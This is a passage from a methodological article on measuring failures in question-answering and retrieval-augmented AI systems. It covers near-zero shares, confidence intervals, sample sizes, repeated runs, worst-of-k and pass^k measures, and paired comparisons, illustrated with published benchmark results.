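| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
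| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Geometric mean, zeros replaced by 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The average over answered questions helps show where a system loses marks. Z's usable answers are good, so its developer should start with the three failures. But this average is a misleading measure of quality, because a system can raise it by failing more often. If Z also failed, and scored 0, on the question where it now scores 0.6, its overall average would fall to 0.77, but its average over answered questions would rise to 0.96.

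Its definition also varies. Hussain and Nielbo left out only the queries for which the search found nothing, so a wrong answer still counted. On that definition, Z would score 16/19, or 0.84. Evaluators should therefore report which questions they left out and how many.

### Why percentiles jump

The cumulative curve shows the fraction of answers at or below each score. Every figure in the table can be read or calculated from it, except the average over answered questions when wrong and declined answers need separating. For Z, the curve starts at 10 per cent, rises to 15 per cent at a score of 0.05 and stays flat until 0.6. It then climbs in steps of 5 percentage points to 40 per cent at 0.95, and jumps to 100 per cent at 1. The area above the curve, between 0 and 1, equals the average score. X, Y and Z have the same average, so this area is the same for all three, although their curves are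 very different.

The near-zero share and the percentiles can both be read from the cumulative distribution curve, which shows the percentage of answers at or below each score. The near-zero share is the curve's height at a chosen threshold near zero, and a percentile is the score at which the curve reaches a chosen percentage. When scores have two peaks, near 0 and 1, the curve is nearly flat between them. Moving the threshold slightly within this flat region hardly changes the share, but moving from one percentile to the next can change the score from 0 to nearly 1.

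Y is the extreme case, since its 20th percentile is 0 and its 21st is 1. A report that gave only the 25th percentile would make Y look better than X, and one that gave only the 10th would make it look far worse. The median has the same problem. It is 1 for a system with 49 per cent zeros and 51 per cent perfect scores, and 0 if those shares are reversed.

A percentile can also depend on the software used to calculate it. By the definition above, Z's 15th percentile is its third-lowest score, 0.05. Many programs instead interpolate between neighbouring scores by default, and the most common method gives 0.52, which none of the answers received.

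### When the mean of the worst answers helps

If at least 5 per cent of a system's scores are zero, the mean of its worst 5 per cent is zero. It is therefore 0 for a system that fails completely on 6 per cent of questions and also for Claude Opus 4.6 on ListQA, which did so on 39 per cent. When all scores are 0 or 1, and $z$ is the share of zeros, the mean of the worst fraction $a$ of the answers is

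$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{z}{a}\right)$$

With $a$ at 5 per cent and 2 per cent zeros, the result is 0.6. Until it reaches 0, this figure is the share of zeros on a different scale. After that, it contains less information than the share.

The mean of the worst answers is more useful when failures differ in severity, as harmful answers do. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. Higher scores mean more harm on this test, so the worst 5 per cent of each model's answers are the 45 or so with the highest scores.

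Abhishek and colleagues first combined the ratings into a harm score $H$ between 0 and 1. On that scale, the mean of the worst 5 per cent was between 0.96 and 1.00 for ten of the eleven models, which left little room to tell them apart. They therefore used a logarithmic scale as their main one:

$$L = -\ln(1 - H + 0.000001)$$

On this scale, a response with $H = 0.99$ scores about 4.6 and one with $H = 0.999$ scores about 6.9. The means of the worst 5 per cent of responses ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Of two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher mean for its worst 5 per cent (3.78 against 3.50).

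That was the only change in the order of the eleven models, so ranking them by average or by tail gives almost the same result. Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their published figures for whole models contain no such pair. When two models' tail figures differ by a factor of two or more, their averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The study is a good example of how to calculate the measure, but weaker evidence that the average hides much in this test.

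They also resampled the prompts to see how much the tail figures might vary, and found that some neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable. They recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them strictly, which is sensible when a figure rests on 45 responses.

### What the geometric mean does with zeros

In document search, scores of exactly zero are fairly rare because the system returns up to 1,000 documents. If a query has ten relevant documents and the system finds only one, in 500th place, the average precision is still 0.0002. A wrong answer to a question often scores exactly 0, so the constant that replaces zero has far more influence in question answering.

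If a fraction $z$ of the scores are zeros, making the constant that replaces them ten times smaller multiplies the geometric mean by $10^{-z}$. For Z, with 10 per cent zeros, each tenfold reduction lowers the mean by about a fifth. For Claude Opus 4.6 on ListQA, replacing zeros with 0.00001 instead of 0.01 would divide the geometric mean by about 15, even though the answers are the same.

The constant that replaces zeros can also decide which system ranks first. Suppose a poor system scores 0.3 on every question, so its geometric mean is 0.30. If the constant is 0.01, Y, which gives four perfect answers out of five, has a geometric mean of 0.40 and ranks above the poor system. If the constant is 0.001, Y's geometric mean falls to 0.25 and it ranks below, although few users would prefer a system whose every answer is mostly wrong.

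Tomlinson had already objected to this effect in document search. When the constant is 0.00001, raising an AP score from 0.00001 to 0.01 counts for more than raising it from 0.01 to 1, although a user would hardly notice the first improvement.

Some tests for question answering still report the geometric mean. BioASQ's *Oracle*, the results page of a biomedical question-answering challenge, lists it beside MAP for document retrieval. In one early batch of questions, a system had a MAP of 0.0892 and a geometric mean of 0.0005. A gap that large means many queries scored close to zero. To work out how many, a reader would need the constant and the individual scores, and it would be easier to count the failures directly from those scores.

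### Is the threshold arbitrary?

The near-zero share depends on the threshold chosen. An answer that scores 0.11 is hardly better than one that scores 0.09, yet a threshold of 0.1 counts only the second as a failure. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the results can also choose one that favours a particular system. Suppose one system scores 0 on 8 of 100 questions and above 0.5 on the rest. Another scores 0 on 2 questions, 0.15 on 10 and above 0.5 on the rest. With a threshold of 0.1, the first system fails on 8 per cent of questions and the second on 2 per cent. With a threshold of 0.2, the first still fails on 8 per cent, but the second fails on 12 per cent.

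The evaluator can prevent this by writing down the threshold before scoring any system. If the scale is new, the evaluator can use a few trial questions, left out of the results, to find where the gap is between bad and usable answers.

The threshold should also correspond to a kind of answer that people can recognise. On the rubric of Verma and colleagues, a threshold of 1 covers only the marks for wrong and invented answers. For F1, the evaluator could set the threshold at the highest score that a wrong answer gets by sharing a stray word with the reference. TREC's cutoff of ten is roughly the number of results a person sees on the first page.

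A description also makes the count easier to check. The Noisy Channel, a blog on search, suggested counting results bad enough to make a user swear. Its author argued that raters who don't know what a user wanted can't find the best result, but can still tell whether a result is plausible. Similarly, two people should agree more often on whether an answer is worthless than on whether it deserves a 6 or a 7.

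Finally, the evaluator should publish the share at several thresholds. The next table gives these shares for Z and for a system whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Z | Evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 50% |

For Z, any threshold from 0.05 to just under 0.6 gives the same share of failed answers. If scores are evenly spread, there is no separate group of failures to count, and doubling the threshold doubles the share. A reader then needs the cumulative curve or the shares at several thresholds.

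Tomlinson's runs from 2004 show how such a check can support a comparison. The run with the highest MAP had no relevant document in first place for 37 per cent of the new queries, none in the top five for 16 per cent and none in the top ten for 16 per cent. The corresponding figures for the run that missed the top ten on only three queries were 29, 12 and 6 per cent. This second run did better at all three cutoffs, so its advantage did not depend on choosing ten. However, the size of its advantage varied with the cutoff and is uncertain with only 49 queries.

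### A minimal report

For most question-answering tests, a short table is enough. It should give the average score, the share of answers scoring near zero and the causes of those scores, the share with perfect scores, and the average over answered questions. It should also give the number of questions and an uncertainty interval for each figure. The evaluator first corrects misparsed and misgraded answers, so that the remaining near-zero answers are wrong, declined or empty.

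| Figure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 20, each answered once | |
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Near-zero share (score of 0.1 or less) | 15% (3 answers) | 5 to 36% |
| Near-zero because wrong | 10% (2 answers) | 3 to 30% |
| Near-zero because declined | 5% (1 answer) | 1 to 24% |
| Near-zero because empty | 0% (0 answers) | 0 to 16% |
| Perfect-score rate | 60% (12 answers) | 39 to 78% |
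| Average over answered questions | 0.94 (17 answers) | 0.88 to 1.00 |

The intervals use the Wilson method for the shares and the t distribution for the averages. They are very wide because 20 questions are far too few for a real test. Without them, a reader might take 15 per cent as a reliable failure rate, although these answers are compatible with a rate anywhere from one in twenty to more than one in three.

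A note under the table should state the scoring rule, any judge used and its instructions, and the score given to a declined answer. Evaluators should also choose the main figure for comparing systems in advance, because most systems will come first on at least one of several figures.

The percentiles, the mean of the worst answers and the geometric mean are optional. The mean of the worst 5 per cent is worth adding when fewer than 5 per cent of answers fail completely, or when some failures do much more harm than others. Anyone who reports a geometric mean should state the constant. Publishing the score of every question in a file is more useful still, because readers can then draw the cumulative curve, try other thresholds and compare two systems question by question.

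## How many questions and repeated runs does a failure rate need?

With 20 answers, the interval around System Z's near-zero share was very wide. Larger tests narrow it, but failures are usually rare, so even a test with hundreds of questions may contain only a few. If 10 of 200 answers score near zero, the share is 5 per cent, and its 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 2.7 to 9.0 per cent, or from about one question in 37 to one in 11.

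*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A 95 per cent interval estimates the failure share over that whole set. The method used to calculate it produces intervals that contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 such draws.

### Why the usual formula breaks down

For right-or-wrong marks, Miller recommended the normal approximation, which takes the observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ questions and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

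$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 10 failures in 200, the normal approximation gives 2.0 to 8.0 per cent, which is roughly right. For 2 failures in 100, it gives an impossible lower limit of −0.7 per cent. For no failures it gives 0 ± 0, as if the system could never fail. The interval also has zero width when every attempt fails. *LatentMD* (2026), a test of formatting errors, gives the example of 180 failures in 180 attempts, where the normal approximation runs from 100 to 100 per cent and the Wilson interval from 97.9 to 100.

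Miller's formula assumes a large test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that many newer tests have only tens or hundreds of questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They simulated 80,000 small tests with known true accuracies. On tests with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time.

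That shortfall looks mild because the true accuracies in the simulation were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that with fewer than 50 cases and shares near 0 or 1, the intervals sometimes contained the true share 60 per cent of the time or less. This happens because a small test can miss rare failures entirely. If a system fails on 5 per cent of questions, a test of 20 questions finds no failures 36 per cent of the time ($0.95^{20} = 0.36$), and the interval is then 0 to 0, which misses the true share.

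The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true share instead of from the observed one. It keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed share. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{2n\hat{p} + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{z^2 + 4n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}}{2(n + z^2)}$$

The interval is centred on what the observed share would be with about four imaginary answers added, two failed and two successful. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one that initially assumes all values of the true share are equally likely.

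In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) made the same choice for single shares after simulating tests with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also warns against using the bootstrap for tests this small. This popular method draws new samples from the observed scores to see how much the result varies, so it also gives a range of 0 to 0 when the test contains no failures.

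### When no answer fails

A test without failures still sets an upper limit. If the true share is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule of three, no failures in 100 questions still allows a true share of about 3 per cent. The Wilson interval goes up to 3.7 per cent because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5 per cent for error at the top.

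Kothari (2026), in *ArrivalBench*, applied the rule to 40 programming tasks. Language models wrote programs that keep a data table up to date, and Kothari ran each program on data that arrived late, twice or in the wrong order. A program failed silently if it produced a wrong table without an error message. When the prompt warned of such problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs had no silent failures, which Kothari reported as a rate of 0 per cent with an upper limit of 7.5 per cent.

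Kothari calculated the limit by dividing 3 by the number of tasks, 40, rather than the number of checks, 1,575, all of which the programs had passed. The checks came from five programs for each task, with seven or eight checks per program, so they show little about how the model would do on a new task. Dividing by 1,575 would have given a limit of only 0.2 per cent.

Even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent matters for a widely used system. At 10,000 questions a day, it would mean about ten failures daily, but a test of 100 questions would miss it nine times out of ten. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful reply, even if it had not done so, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 questions to forecast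 the risk across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the real risk 86 per cent of the time. The method shows whether a rare failure is likely to appear at all, but a factor of ten is too coarse for comparing two systems.

### How many questions are enough

The number depends on the purpose. An evaluator may want to know the share to within a few points, or to show that one system fails less often than another. For the second purpose, with separate samples of independent questions for each system, the usual formula is

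$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true failure shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives 80 per cent power, so the test detects a real difference four times out of five. Distinguishing a failure share of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent takes about 430 questions per system.

The margins in the next table come from Anglin's sample sizes for success rates, which apply equally to failure rates. The last column follows from the formula.

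| Failure share | Questions for ±5 points | Questions for ±2.5 points | Questions per system to tell it from half that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | 314 | about 900 |
| 10% | 145 | 562 | about 430 |
| 20% | 245 | 983 | about 200 |
| 30% | 320 | 1,288 | about 120 |

When failures are rare, estimating their rate within a fixed margin takes fewer questions, but comparing two systems takes many more. A margin of 5 percentage points is of little use when the failure rate is 5 per cent. Asking both systems the same questions and comparing their answers one by one usually takes fewer questions than the last column lists.

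No fixed number works for every test. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed finished tests of AI agents to see how early a partial run would have picked the same winner as the full test. Huang required few wrong verdicts and allowed at most a quarter of the comparisons to stay undecided. Meeting those limits took 15 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, which has agents operate everyday apps, but 90 per cent, or about 450 of 500, in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

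### Questions about the same document

All these figures assume that the result on one question says nothing about the next. Test authors often write several questions about one document, and if the search step cannot find it, they all fail together. Anglin describes a standard correction for this, the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(B-1)$$

$B$ is the number of questions per document, and $\rho$ is the intra-class correlation, the fraction of the variance in results that comes from differences between documents. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would produce an equally precise estimate.

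Suppose the 200 questions came from 20 documents, with ten questions each and a $\rho$ of 0.3. The design effect is 3.7, so the questions give only as much information as 54 independent ones. The interval around the 5 per cent share widens from 2.7–9.0 to 1.6–14.4. Anglin's simulations show that the interval needs a further small correction for the number of documents, which widens it to 1.5–15.2. If all ten failures came from one missing document, the evidence is one failure in 20 documents, with an interval from 0.9 to 23.6 per cent.

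Miller measured the effect on three published tests using Anthropic models. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the increase in the standard error.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H (questions on shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | about 2,900 |
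| MGSM (each maths problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | about 700 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP but gives a more reliable average. These results are for average scores, and the correlation between failures could be higher or lower. The software library *evalci* (2026) computes Miller's correction from a table of individual scores. The correction is unreliable when there are few documents, and Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals of the right width.

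It is better to plan for this when writing the test. With ten questions per document and a $\rho$ of 0.3, telling a failure rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent would take about 1,600 questions per system instead of 430. With two questions per document, it would take about 560.

### Errors by the judge

A Wilson interval accounts for chance in choosing questions, but not for a judge's errors in marking the answers. Arawjo simulated what happens when researchers find that a judge agrees well with people on a small sample and then rely on the judge's marks alone. For pass-or-fail marks, better agreement made false findings rarer but did not eliminate them. For marks from 1 to 5, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement, by several common measures, was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

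Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, a method that uses the human marks to correct the judge's result. In its simplest form,

$$\text{corrected share} = J_{\text{all}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - J_{\text{sample}})$$

where $J$ is the near-zero share according to the judge and $H$ the share according to people. Suppose a judge finds 8 per cent near-zero answers among 1,000. On a random sample of 200 of them, it finds 9 per cent and people find 6 per cent. The corrected share is 8 + (6 − 9), or 5 per cent. Its interval has to include the uncertainty of the human sample, so it is wider than the judge's marks alone would suggest. The judge still helps. When the squared correlation between its marks and the human ones is 0.4, adding it is worth about as much as having 1.5 times as many human marks. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers the judge too poor to use.

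### Hard questions or unlucky runs?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer in one run and a worthless one in the next. Suppose Systems H and U both fail on 10 per cent of questions in a single run. System H always fails on the same tenth of the questions, because they are too hard for it. System U can answer every question, but each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

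One run cannot distinguish System H from System U. After five runs, System H has failed at least once on 10 per cent of the questions, and System U on 41 per cent ($1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$).

H's developer should read the failed questions and look for missing documents, bad searches or gaps in the model's knowledge. Asking H the same question again doesn't help, so a user whose work depends on one of the failed topics will never get a good answer. U's developer can leave the documents alone and work on catching bad attempts. If the software can recognise a failure, such as an empty or broken reply, one retry cuts the failure rate from 10 to 1 per cent. If it cannot, taking the answer that at least two of three attempts agree on would cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

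Real systems lie between H and U. Chong's study, where three of 24 questions produced most of the low scores, was closer to H, and so was *ArrivalBench*. Without a warning in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol failed silently in 7.0 per cent of its attempts, with five attempts per task. If every attempt had been equally likely to fail, about 12 of the 40 tasks would have had at least one failure. Only five did, and the model failed in a little over half of its attempts at those five. All five failed again when Kothari repeated the whole experiment. Across all eleven models, 213 of the 243 tasks with failures failed again in the repeat.

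Two runs are enough for a first estimate. If a share $p$ of answers fails in each run and a share $d$ of questions fails in both, the correlation between runs is

$$r = \frac{d - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 for System H and 0 for System U. If 10 per cent of questions fail in each of two runs and 6 per cent fail in both, $r$ is 0.56. Repeated answers to one question form a group, as questions about one document do, so $r$ can replace $\rho$ in the design effect, with $B$ as the number of runs.

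Treating related trials as independent makes results look far too certain. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models reason in games, intervals that kept related trials together were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals, which assumed every trial was independent.

New questions always measure the failure share at least as well as repeats do. With one answer to each of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a 10 per cent share is 0.95 points for both systems. With five answers to each of 200 questions, it stays at 0.95 for System U but rises to 2.1 for System H, because System H's repeats add no information. Repeats are useful when good questions are scarce, or when the developer needs to know which kind of failure to fix. In an example by Miller where questions range evenly from impossible to certain,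 a second run reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Setting the model to always pick its most likely word makes repeated runs agree, but it also changes the failure rate. A model that normally gets a true-or-false question wrong 60 per cent of the time will get it wrong every time with this setting, and one that gets it wrong 40 per cent of the time will get it right every time. Miller advises against changing the setting just to reduce variation. The evaluator should test with the settings that users will have.

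### The worst of k attempts

Two measures turn repeated runs into a single figure. Worst-at-k is the average score users would get if they always received the worst of $k$ answers. With $n$ recorded answers to each of $M$ questions, its expected value is

$$\text{worst@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\; s_{j(i)}$$

where $s_{j(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest score on question $j$. The fraction is the chance that this score is the lowest among $k$ answers picked at random. If a question has nine perfect answers and one worthless one, its worst-at-5 is 0.5, because half of all possible picks include the worthless answer.

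HealthBench, a 2025 test with 5,000 health conversations and marking schemes written by doctors, made worst-case scoring prominent in medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), performance on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case, although average scores had doubled within a year. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used ten answers to each of 60 cases. At $k = 10$, the specialised model MedGPT lost about a third of its score, and Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the same measure to 74 dental cases.

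These drops are less alarming than they sound. If every answer were either right or worthless and failures were random, a loss of two thirds at $k = 10$ would mean that about 11 per cent of single answers fail, and a loss of one third would mean that about 4 per cent fail. Worst-at-k also falls when nothing fails. For example, if the scores on every question are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, it drops from 0.80 for one answer to 0.64 for the worst of ten. To measure collapse, an evaluator should count the questions with at least one near-zero answer in $k$ runs.

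### Success on all k attempts

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure for tasks that an agent either completes or does not. The agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop, such as changing a booking. Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that it succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the estimate is

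$$\text{pass}^k = \operatorname{average}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

This is the fraction of all sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. For 8 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, it gives 56/252, or 0.22. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power would give 0.33, but this method overestimates on average because the observed rate is uncertain. For right-or-wrong marks, pass^k and worst-at-k are equal because the lowest mark is 1 only if all marks are 1.

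The similarly named pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. It suits a programmer who can run every version and keep the one that works, but not a customer, who gets only one attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for reliability testing partly because its failures are realistic, such as giving wrong information or breaking company policy.

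*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate of a single run. The result is the chance that a task solved once is also solved the next two times, so it separates consistency from ability.

| Measure | System H (hard questions) | System U (unlucky runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 90% | 90% |
| Success in all of 5 runs (pass^5) | 90% | 59% |
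| Success in at least one of 5 runs (pass@5) | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Pass^3 divided by success in one run | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Such figures describe the whole test and are much less reliable for a single question. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes Wilson intervals even for three attempts at one task, but these are so wide that three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44 per cent.

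### When a whole run goes wrong

Chance can also affect how a system is built, so one unlucky random choice can spoil its answers to many questions at once. In *When Does GEPA Merge Help?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied GEPA, a program that automatically improves a system's prompts. A language model reads wrong answers and rewrites the prompts, and an optional step called merge combines two improved versions. They tried nine merge settings on five tests, most of them multi-step question answering, with two models. They ran each of the 90 combinations once, with one random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), and tested each result on 300 questions.

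Three of the 90 results were catastrophic, scoring 22 to 36 points below the same system without merge. Zhao and colleagues found plausible causes, such as prompts that had grown too long for a small model. But when they reran catastrophic settings for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with two other seeds, the scores came within a few points of the system without merge. Even without merge, scores on the noisier tests had a standard deviation of 3 to 5 points between seeds.

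The 300 questions could not have revealed this, because they precisely measure one finished system, not what another seed would produce. The reruns show that those settings do not always fail, but two reruns are too few to show that they are safe, because a setting that fails in a third of runs would succeed in both 44 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues built a check that blocks risky merges, and none of 29 runs with it fell more than 10 points below the system without merge. They point out that the comparison is not fully controlled. There are also too few runs to show that the check prevents catastrophes. At a catastrophe rate of 3 in 90, 29 runs without any check would have a 37 per cent chance of producing none. By the rule of three, it would take about 90 runs without a catastrophe to show that the check had brought the rate below that level.

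## What changes when retrieval-augmented systems are compared by failures as well as averages?

When one system has a higher average than another, it may fail less often, give more perfect answers or score higher on partly correct ones. Few published results show which. One exception is *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026), a test of 900 search tasks in 17 fields. One task is to list every country with 1 to 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85 per cent. The system has to find the figures on the open web. Other tasks have a single answer.

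A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which items in each reply matched the reference list. Every reply then fell into one of four categories.

| Category | What the reply contains | F1 of a list |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Every right item and nothing else | 1 |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every right item and at least one wrong one | Between 0 and 1 |
| Partially correct | Some of the right items, with or without wrong ones | Between 0 and 1 |
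| Fully incorrect | No right item | 0 |

A list of the planets that includes Pluto belongs in the second category, with an F1 of 16/17, or 0.94. The fully correct share is the perfect-score rate, and the fully incorrect share is the near-zero share when the threshold is exactly zero.

The next table gives the results for five of the ten systems, with 95 per cent margins where Gupta and colleagues published them. The partially correct share is 100 minus the other three shares. One passage in the paper's text swaps the fully correct rates of the top two systems, so the figures here come from the paper's results table.

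| System | Fully correct (%) | Correct with extras (%) | Partially correct (%) | Fully incorrect (%) | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 ± 3.2 | 10.3 ± 2.0 | 13.7 | 10.0 ± 2.0 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro High | 65.2 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.8 | 12.6 | 14.1 ± 2.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 ± 3.2 | 9.9 ± 2.0 | 20.8 | 12.8 ± 2.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 High | 59.4 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 ± 2.6 | 73.2 |
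| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 ± 3.3 | 11.7 ± 2.1 | 23.9 | 20.1 ± 2.6 | 66.5 |

GPT-5 High gave more fully correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but had a lower average, because it got nothing right on one task in five, compared with one in eight for Gemini. GPT-5 High and o3 Deep Research failed completely about equally often, and the whole gap of nearly 7 points in F1 between them comes from answers that were at least partly right.

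One task shows how a complete failure can differ from a partial one. The task was to find major US airports whose punctuality ranking had improved. GPT-5 Pro found an Excel file that seemed to hold all the data, said it could not open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept searching elsewhere, and got part of the answer.

### What the ranking depends on

The published figures also give the average quality of the answers that were neither perfect nor worthless. Fully correct answers score 1 and fully incorrect ones score 0, so the rest of the average must come from the answers in between:

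$$\text{F1 of the answers in between} = \frac{\text{average F1} - \text{fully correct}}{100\% - \text{fully correct} - \text{fully incorrect}}$$

For GPT-5 High this is 13.8/20.7, or 67 per cent. The other three top systems are also at 66 or 67 per cent, and the six weaker ones are at 58 to 64 per cent. The true figure for incomplete lists may be a little higher, because some of the replies in between may have scored 0. On a single-answer task, a reply such as "Canberra or Sydney" counts as a failure even though it contains the right answer.

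If every answer that was neither perfect nor worthless had scored 66.5 per cent, none of the top four averages would have changed by more than 0.2 points. Their order therefore depends almost entirely on how many answers were perfect and how many were worthless.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. For two separate samples, the margin of error for a gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. GPT-5 High's rate of fully incorrect answers is 7.1 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, about twice the margin of 3.4, which is good evidence that it fails more often. Its 2.9-point lead in fully correct answers is smaller than the margin of 4.6, so there isn't good evidence that it gives more of them.

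Gupta and colleagues give no margins for F1, but the shares limit what they can be. The margin for the 3.6-point gap between these two averages must be between about 3.3 and 4.0 points, depending on how much the scores of the incomplete answers varied. The difference in averages is therefore borderline, unlike the clear difference in failures.

The top two systems have nearly the same percentage of fully correct answers. Their intervals for fully incorrect answers overlap slightly, but the 4.2-point gap is larger than its 3.0-point margin, so this difference is probably real, at least among the answers the percentages cover.

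Newer models have overtaken all these systems. LLM Stats lists an F1 of 0.931 for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, and LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* lists 95.0 per cent for Kimi K3 in July. OpenRouter, which offers access to many models, counts an answer only if its list is complete and has no extra items, and gives 73.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

None of these later figures is broken down into the four categories. With an average F1 of 95.0 per cent, anywhere from none to 5 per cent of the answers could be worthless. With a complete-list rate of 73.0 per cent, each of the remaining 27 per cent of answers could have missed one item or every item. The January results are out of date as a ranking, but they are still the more useful example of how to report a ranking.

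### Which questions each system fails on

Two systems that each fail on 20 per cent of questions may fail on the same questions or on entirely different ones. Comparing their answers question by question, in a paired comparison, can distinguish these cases.

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary RAG with GraphRAG, which turns the documents into a network before searching. A language model extracts people, places and other entities from the text and links the related ones. The version they tested also groups the entities into communities and summarises each community. A search then returns the entities closest to the question, with their links and summaries. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers for both systems.

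On MultiHop-RAG, a test whose questions mostly need several pieces of evidence, RAG answered 67.0 per cent correctly and GraphRAG 69.0 per cent. Han and colleagues also counted the questions that only one system got right, so we can work out by subtraction how many both got right and how many both got wrong.

| | GraphRAG right | GraphRAG wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG right | 55.4% | 11.6% | 67.0% |
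| RAG wrong | 13.6% | 19.4% | 33.0% |
| Total | 69.0% | 31.0% | 100% |

The average scores of RAG and GraphRAG are 2 points apart, but the systems had different outcomes on 25.2 per cent of the questions. Switching from RAG to GraphRAG would turn wrong answers into right ones on more than one question in eight, and right answers into wrong ones on almost as many.

McNemar's test checks whether one system fails more often than the other. It ignores the questions that both got right or both got wrong, since these cannot favour either. If the systems were equally likely to fail, each remaining question would be like a coin toss. With $b$ questions that only the first system got right and $c$ that only the second did, the test statistic is

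$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. With fewer than about 25 such questions, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The published percentages fit a test of 2,556 questions, which makes $b$ about 296 and $c$ about 347. The statistic is 51²/643, or 4.05. The p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the systems were equal, is 0.04, so GraphRAG's lead is only just detectable. If the two systems had answered separate sets of 2,556 questions with the same results, the p-value would have been 0.13. Pairing helped as much as having 1.7 times as many questions.

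For graded scores, the same table works with "near-zero" in place of "wrong". A second table can count perfect answers. McNemar's test then applies to each table separately.

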